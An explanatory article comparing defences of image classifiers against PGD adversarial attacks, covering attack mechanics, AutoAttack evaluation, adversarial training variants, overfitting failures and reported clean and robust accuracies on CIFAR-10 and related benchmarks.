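# Adversarial training, gradient quantization and interval bound propagation as defences against PGD attacks: clean and robust accuracy compared

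## What is a PGD attack, and how is resistance to it measured?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Neural networks that classify images mostly lack it, so an attacker can usually make one mislabel a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find such changes.

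The three defences against PGD work differently. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images while it learns. Gradient quantization rounds the network's inputs or internal numbers, which spoils the signal that PGD follows. Interval bound propagation trains a network so that a computer can prove its resistance. No experiment seems to have run all three on the same network, so comparing them means combining a same-network study of adversarial training and interval bounds with separate studies of quantization. However, the accuracy figures in those studies often mean different things, and when they do, they can't be used for this comparison.

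### How the attack works

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values), computes a score called a logit for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L, which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training uses it to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

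The attacker's changes to the original input x must be limited, or the attacker could substitute a different picture. The usual limit is the perturbation radius ε, the most that any single input value may change (a bound on the ℓ∞ norm). The permitted inputs form a box centred on x. An adversarial example is a point in that box that the model misclassifies, although it classifies x correctly. The standard setting also assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the weights and can compute any gradient. This assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker, because a network with no adversarial example in the box is also safe from attackers who know less.

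Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave PGD the form in common use:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The attacker computes the gradient at the current point xₜ and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every input value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the box back to the nearest edge. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Because the result can depend on the starting point, the attacker often runs the attack several times from random points in the box, and it counts as successful if any run succeeds.

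As an example, a classifier with two inputs computes the score f = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 and predicts class 1 when f is positive. The input is (0.5, 0.5), its correct class is 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.04. The attack raises the loss by lowering f, which it does by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂. For simplicity, it starts at the original input.

| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Score f |
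|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54) | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.42, 0.58) | −0.04 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.40, 0.60) | −0.10 |

The second step already produces an adversarial example. The third goes outside the box, and projection moves the point back to a corner, where f is as low as it can get there. For this classifier, that can be checked by hand, because the score can fall by at most (2 + 1) × ε, which is 0.3. If ε were 0.05, the score could fall by only 0.15, to 0.05, which proves that no attack within the box could succeed. Deep networks are nonlinear, so their gradient changes from point to point, and this simple calculation can't find the minimum or prove safety.

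### Test sets and their usual radii

Robustness research relies on a few public image datasets, each with its usual values of ε. MNIST consists of small greyscale handwritten digits, and the usual values are 0.1 and 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. These are large, and Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed more than 0.5 could turn every image a uniform grey. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, for which *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of provable defences, uses 2/255 and 8/255. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in a hundred classes, usually tested at 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced collection with 200 classes, which *CTBENCH* tests at 1/255. ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger pictures, and is usually tested at 4/255, the value that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for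 its public ranking of robust models.

A network's accuracy under attack at one radius is weak evidence of its accuracy at another. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on attacks of radius 0.1, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in MNIST's format. The network classified 72.98% of test images correctly under PGD at radius 0.1 and 8.35% at radius 0.2.

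### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack can change each input by up to a specified ε. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved that no change within ε alters the answer.

The ideal measure is true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example anywhere in the box. Croce and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means roughly that no known algorithm handles every case quickly. Researchers can instead bound it from both sides. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a valid proof for an input means that no adversarial example exists there. Accuracy under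 any attack is an upper bound, because an attack cannot find an adversarial example that does not exist. A weak verifier therefore makes a model look less robust than it is, while a weak attack makes it look more robust.

The largest MNIST network in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had a clean accuracy of 98.34%. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 93.88% under PGD with 200 steps and 10 random starts, and its certified accuracy was 91.95%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between those last two figures, a narrow range of about two points.

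Certified accuracy can also be a very loose lower bound on robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, and its accuracy was 35.93% under a strong set of attacks at 8/255. They list its certified accuracy as approximately zero because their verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Those timeouts are not evidence that adversarial examples exist for the images that survived the attacks, so the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between 0 and 36%.

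### Why surviving PGD is not proof

Robust accuracy falls as the attacker uses more steps and restarts. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their own MNIST network at ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered their network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

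They had reason to think this decline would soon level off. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for five images from each of the two test sets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. If so, a thorough PGD test would be nearly as good as a proof against all such attacks.

Gowal and colleagues found an image that PGD failed to attack even though an adversarial example existed. The image is an eight, number 1,365 in the MNIST test set, and they had trained the network for provable robustness at ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts never changed the network's answer. A complete verifier, which given enough time decides exactly whether an adversarial example exists, then searched the whole box of allowed perturbations and found a version that the network classifies as a two.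 Their plots of the loss around the image suggest two causes. The adversarial examples were in a corner of the box, and PGD can bounce between the edges without reaching the corner if its step size does not shrink enough. Over much of the box, the gradient also pointed towards a different spot, where the network still classified the image correctly.

One digit might be an exception. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested the conjecture more directly. Its attack computes bounds on the network's output over a small region, uses the slope of those bounds to move to a promising area, and runs ordinary PGD from there. On two MNIST images, PGD alone found nothing from 100,000 random starts, while the guided attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of them. Wang and colleagues chose those images from the ones where PGD fails and their attack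 works, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Success rates are a better guide to how common they are. On the MNIST network that Mądry's group released as a public challenge, PGD broke 7.2% of the images and the guided attack 11.6%, so the conjecture was wrong, though not badly wrong for that network.

Running PGD for more steps often helps little. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that when PGD fails on an image, it often ends up alternating between the same two points on the edge of the box. The gradient points outward, the step overshoots, projection brings the point back, and the next step undoes the last. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so once it returns to an earlier point it repeats the same cycle forever. Stopping at the first repeat left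 the measured accuracy unchanged and saved about 90% of the steps or more on eight of the twelve defended networks they tested. On two others it saved less than 2%, so cycling is not universal. When PGD succeeds, it tends to do so quickly, with a median of two or three steps. In a reported 1,000-step attack, the steps after the first 70 may therefore have added nothing.

Durgule warns against another shortcut, judging robustness from how the loss climbs during a PGD run. He compared two networks, one trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at 0.2. In a PGD run at ε = 0.1, their average final losses were close (0.388 and 0.440), and so were their robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). At ε = 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. This gap supports his warning less than it would if he had also recorded the losses at ε = 0.2. The experiment does show that a network can resist PGD well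 at one radius and fail at a larger one.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, many defences looked strong under their inventors' own PGD tests. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence.

The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically to deal with the bouncing. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

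The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss, because cross-entropy can fail when a network's scores are large, even if the defence wasn't designed to cause this. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and two wrong classes scores of 2 and 1. Multiplying all scores by 20 leaves every prediction the same, but the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink to around e⁻¹⁶⁰ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to step in. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradient is uninformative, although adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein's replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is minus the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the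 example it is −8/9 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign the input to another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that improve the attack, judged only by the model's output scores. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

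Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published networks with no random component. For all but one network, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for 8. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks, from Carmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al., show why one attack is not enough. The radius is 8/255 (0.031 for Xiao et al., practically the same), and all figures are percentages.

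| Network | Clean | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | As first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On Carmon's network, which was made robust by adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks give similar results. On Xiao's network, FAB has no effect and the gradient-free attack is the most effective. Pang's network appears almost invulnerable to the first attack but has no robustness. AutoAttack also narrows the possible range of robust accuracy for Gowal's large MNIST network. It lowers the network's accuracy to 92.83%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 91.95% and 92.83%.

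How much AutoAttack adds to plain PGD depends on the network. Doldo and colleagues found that 1,000-step PGD came within 1 point of RobustBench's figures for all but one of their ImageNet networks, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. They also report that plain PGD is often stronger than the self-adjusting variant. On Carmon's network, for instance, plain PGD left 62.02% accuracy and the variant left 69.35%. But Croce and Hein got 61.74% when they ran the variant with the same loss on a network of the same name and clean accuracy, so a difference in set-up probably explains the higher figure. AutoAttack made a clear difference in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), where a CIFAR-10 network trained with a one-step attack kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack remains a common yardstick,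 which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its result is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and the attack relies heavily on gradients. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude from RobustBench any network whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as one that quantizes its inputs. Gradient-based attacks are ineffective against such a network, and gradient-free attacks like Square are generally weaker, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

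## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is still learning and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss low on average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause inside the box around it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

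Here δ is the attacker's change to the image, and E is the average over images and their labels. The defender chooses weights to minimize the average loss, and the attacker, who knows those weights, then chooses δ to maximize the loss on each image. If training could push this maximized loss close to zero on average, no attack inside the box would work, because the loss would be low at every point in it.

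Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates both by repeating a short loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random point in its box.
3. Compute the loss at the attacked images, still using the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights a little to lower it.

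Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples for each batch because the weights have changed since the last one. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's group used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Each step takes one gradient computation and the weight update takes another, so training on each batch takes about eight, compared with one in ordinary training.

The two-input classifier from the PGD example illustrates one round of the loop. Its score is f = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, and PGD moved the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6), where f is −0.10. If the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the loss there is 0.74. One gradient step with a learning rate (the step size for the weights) of 1 changes the score to about 2.21x₁ − 0.685x₂ + 0.225. The lowest score in the box is now 0.70, so no attack within ε = 0.1 can succeed on this input.

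*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, applies adversarial training to a small MNIST network. After ordinary training, the network had 98.94% clean accuracy and 29.17% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1. After adversarial training, the same design had 99.15% clean accuracy and 97.17% accuracy under the same attack. According to the chapter, the small gain in clean accuracy is specific to MNIST.

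### Why training can use the gradient at the attacked image

Changing the weights changes the loss at the current worst input and can also make a different input the worst one. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, if there is a single worst input, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at that input. Training can therefore treat the attacked image as a fixed training example.

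This holds for the small classifier. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, its lowest score in the box is 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ + b − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|). At w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, this lowest score changes at a rate of 0.4 per unit of w₁ and 0.6 per unit of w₂. The attacked input is (0.4, 0.6), so the ordinary score at that input changes at the same rates.

Training real networks doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD may find a local maximum instead of the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is still the worst point in some smaller region, so the update helps against an attacker confined to that region. A bad enough local solution can still stall training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that it can give a gradient of zero when the true worst-case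 loss could still fall.

Mądry and colleagues also stated that the gradient at any one loss-maximising input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. The claim can fail when several attacks tie for the highest loss. Suppose that raising one weight by t raises the loss by t at one of the worst inputs and lowers it by 2t at another. Training on the first input lowers the weight, which raises the loss at the second, so the worst-case loss goes up.

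Latorre and colleagues' remedy combines the gradients from several adversarial examples, giving each a weight. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes these weights as the solution to a separate, small optimization problem. The remedy made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. However, Latorre and colleagues concede that plain PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, both very common components, and that current theory can't explain why. The case for the training loop therefore rests mostly on how well the resulting networks resist attack.

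### What a weak attack does to training

The loss at the point PGD finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the box. Adversarial training lowers this bound, but the worst-case loss can stay high if the attack keeps missing the worst points.

Mądry and colleagues showed how much this matters by training CIFAR-10 networks against either seven-step PGD or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from the original image. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 8/255.

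| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Simple | FGSM images | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Simple | PGD images | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The networks trained on FGSM images have high accuracy under FGSM but none under PGD. They even do better on FGSM images than on clean ones, which strongly suggests that something has gone wrong. PGD training gave both networks real resistance, but it lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one.

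Mądry and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity. A network needs a more complicated decision boundary to keep whole boxes on the correct side than to separate individual points. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input.

### TRADES and its weight β

The min-max objective offers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one in a method called TRADES. For one image, the loss in its usual form is:

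L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the box of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

In this formula, f(x) stands for the network's predicted class probabilities. The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart, so the second term penalizes the network for changing its prediction under attack, whether or not that prediction was right. Zhang and colleagues derived the two terms by splitting robust error into mistakes on clean inputs and correct answers too close to the decision boundary. They write the weight as 1/λ and allow other losses in place of KL, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the KL version.

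Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean cross-entropy is 0.223 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.092. With β = 1, the loss is 0.315 and the divergence term supplies 29% of it. With β = 6, the loss is 0.772 and the divergence term supplies 71%, so training mainly penalises changes in the prediction. With β = 0, this is ordinary training. If β were very large, the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to give every image the same prediction, which no attack could change but which would be useless for classification.

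TRADES barely changes the training loop. PGD now maximizes the divergence between the predictions on the perturbed and clean images, which doesn't require the label. This divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, where the gradient is zero, so TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise to the image before running PGD.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks at ten values of β, and the table shows the results for four of them, in percent. The CIFAR-10 figures are for a ResNet-18 (a standard medium-sized network) under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, and the MNIST figures are for a small network under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.1.

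| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is much easier.

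### Choosing the training radius

The training radius ε also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With a larger ε, the network must give the right answer over a larger box around each training image, including places where that answer may conflict with the right answer for other images. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained the same wide network (WideResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-10 at seven radii and attacked each version at several strengths.

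The study's tables list these results under transferred PGD, which means that images produced by attacking one version of a network are tested on another. This distinction is relevant to the study's quantized networks. The networks below are not quantized, so the same network is attacked and tested, and the attack is ordinary white-box PGD with 20 steps. Radii are in units of 1/255 and accuracies are in percent.

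| Training ε | Clean | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 | Attack at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.45 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 88.41 | 81.77 | 62.12 | 22.08 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 88.13 | 82.67 | 70.87 | 41.20 | 17.54 |
| 6 | 88.66 | 81.58 | 72.80 | 49.83 | 28.08 |
| 8 | 85.23 | 79.19 | 71.81 | 53.72 | 35.93 |
| 10 | 83.51 | 76.23 | 69.95 | 55.81 | 39.84 |
| 12 | 82.83 | 71.20 | 66.20 | 54.67 | 42.09 |

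Training at a large radius is a bad choice if the attacks turn out to be small. Against an attack of 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 did 11.5 points worse than the one trained at 4/255. The best training radius was usually a little above the attack's. Against 8/255, training at 10/255 gave 2.1 points more robust accuracy than training at 8/255, but 1.7 points less clean accuracy. Sridhar and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call overdesigning. They don't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, so the differences of about 2 points could be noise.

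The clean accuracy column understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training because the network with ε = 0 is a poor baseline. It trained for only 50 epochs (passes through the training set), while the others trained for 200, and it stopped before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 75. The networks trained at 2, 4 and 6/255 had higher clean accuracy than this baseline, which is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training improved clean accuracy. Mądry's wide network reached 95.2% on clean images, about 10 points more than the network trained at 8/255. The clean accuracy at 12/255 may be too high. An attack of 2/255 lowered it by 11.6 points, but doubling the attack to 4/255 lowered it by only another 5.0, and none of the other adversarially trained networks had such a sudden drop.

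### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD training is slow, researchers kept returning to FGSM, which needs only one attack step. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) explained much of why earlier attempts had failed. FGSM training often leads to what they named catastrophic overfitting, where the network becomes fairly robust at first, but its accuracy under PGD then drops to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images.

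*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run in which accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed at around epoch 13 and accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same moment, on test images as well as training images. The network had overfitted to FGSM rather than to the training images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to gradient masking, which the network learns because it defeats FGSM.

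Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM's examples were too uniform. A step of size ε from the original image changes each pixel by exactly ε, or by nothing where the gradient is zero, so the network never trains on changes in between. They tried starting the step from a random point in the box instead. These are their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, in percent, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

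| Training attack | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The 16/255 result supports their explanation. A step of 2ε moves a pixel to the edge of the box from any starting point, so the random start no longer adds variety, and the collapse returns.

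In Wong and colleagues' own table, seven-step PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than one-step training with a random start, but took 69 minutes against 12. They nevertheless concluded that the one-step method is as effective as PGD training. They also suggested a safeguard that takes little compute, which is to run five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. This only partly rescues a failing run, as the second row of the table shows.

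Later remedies mostly changed how the single step works. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several. N-FGSM strengthens the perturbation and drops the projection back into the box, GradAlign trains the network to have similar gradients at clean and attacked images, and FGSM-MEP starts each attack from information saved in earlier epochs. It is still standard to test fast methods for this problem. *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to show which methods overcome it.

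### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also fail, but more gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked test accuracy under 10-step PGD. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on attacked training images. Rice and colleagues treat this overfitting to the training data, called robust overfitting, as separate from the sudden collapse under FGSM.

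During adversarial training, robust accuracy peaked and then fell on every dataset tested. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it fell from 28.1% at its best to 21.4% at the end of training, and on ImageNet at 4/255 it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. With TRADES, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. Larger networks reached higher peaks but also declined afterwards. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving as training goes on.

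The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set itself to choose when to stop. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking out patches of the training images, and blending pairs of images. Without early stopping, none of these methods ended above 51.2%.

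Early stopping also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training in robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, against 47.0% for Mądry's network under the same attack. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% under a matching attack. The β in TRADES remains useful for setting the balance between robust and clean accuracy.

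Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy peaked at 59.8%. But it swung widely from epoch to epoch and averaged 52.9% at the end, so this gain also depended on stopping at the right time. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) still counted robust overfitting among the faults of the min-max approach.

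## How much clean accuracy do the best adversarially trained models give up?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Undefended networks classify between about 95% and 99.5% of clean images correctly, so the loss is between 2 and 6 points, depending on the network used for comparison. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

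### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

Clean and robust accuracy have both risen a lot since Mądry and colleagues trained their wide network in 2017. The table shows some of the improvements, in percent. The figures for the networks of Rebuffi, Peng and their colleagues come from *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report their own in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The 2017 robust accuracy is against 20-step PGD and the later figures are against AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so robust accuracy has probably risen a little more than the table shows.

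| Year | Network | Main change | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Better data augmentation | 92.23 | 66.58 |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Redesigned network | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | More generated images, better matched to network size | 93.68 | 73.71 |
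| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | Adjustment after training | 93.6 | 75.28 |

Peng's redesign accounts for little of the rise between 2021 and 2023. Another 2023 network had already reached 70.69% by training on images generated by an improved diffusion model, and the redesign added only 0.4 points.

Extra training images seem to explain much of the progress. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet-28-10, the same design as Carmon's network, with plain PGD training and no extra images. It reached 87.49% clean and 50.96% AutoAttack accuracy, which are 2.2 and 8.6 points lower than Carmon's results. PreActResNet-18, a much smaller design, has 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy without extra images, while an older copy of the RobustBench table lists 87.35% and 58.63% for a version trained with 100 million generated images. The training recipes differ in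 other ways too, so the images may not account for all of the improvement. Still, clean and robust accuracy rose together in both cases, whereas raising β in TRADES increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

Bunzel's catalogue ends in 2024, and at least one later robust accuracy figure is higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) kept most of Bartoldson's network fixed and added a final stage that compares an image's internal features with typical features for each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

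This result isn't directly comparable with the 75.28%. The new stage computes the typical features partly from other images in the same batch, so the classification of one image can depend on the others. Its output can also change abruptly, which hinders attacks that follow a gradient. Wang therefore designed a set of attacks for this stage. The unmodified network scored 0.4 points higher under them than it had under AutoAttack in the original study, so Wang's attacks may be slightly weaker.

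### How much further scaling could go

Bartoldson's group wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and varied the quality of the images. They then fitted formulas to the results. For images of perfect quality, the simplest has the form:

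loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, so it reflects both clean and robust performance. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Lower image quality changes B and E. Even with perfect images, E stays at about 0.5, which the group converts to a robust accuracy of roughly 90%.

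The formulas also implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same computation to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then used more computation, with 500 million training samples, to train their record network.

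Scaling alone is unlikely to improve results much further. The group estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. Its largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation this long can easily be wrong by a large factor, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the computation would still be impractical.

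The predicted limit of 90% may be close to human accuracy, even though people have little trouble with most adversarial examples. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network and labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

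With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the group classed 727 of the 2,629 attacked images as invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or looked like something else. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

Three people from one research team are a small sample, so the close match between the two estimates of 90% may be partly luck. The invalid images are better evidence. They show that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a small picture depicts, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. To get a perfect score on this test, the network would have to give answers on those images that a person would call wrong.

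### The gap to undefended networks

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not an undefended network's accuracy on the same images. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of each of 186 RobustBench models with that of an undefended reference. The gap is the model's clean accuracy minus the reference's, so a negative gap means the model is less accurate than the reference.

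*VanillaBench* compares clean accuracy with several references, including an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and the best and median results in the public rankings of Papers with Code, a website that collected published scores. The table shows the mean gaps in percentage points. One of the four tests limits the overall (Euclidean, or ℓ₂) size of the attacker's change instead of the change to each pixel.

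| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to similar design | Gap to median | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −7.59 | −11.41 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −3.50 | −7.11 | −7.71 |
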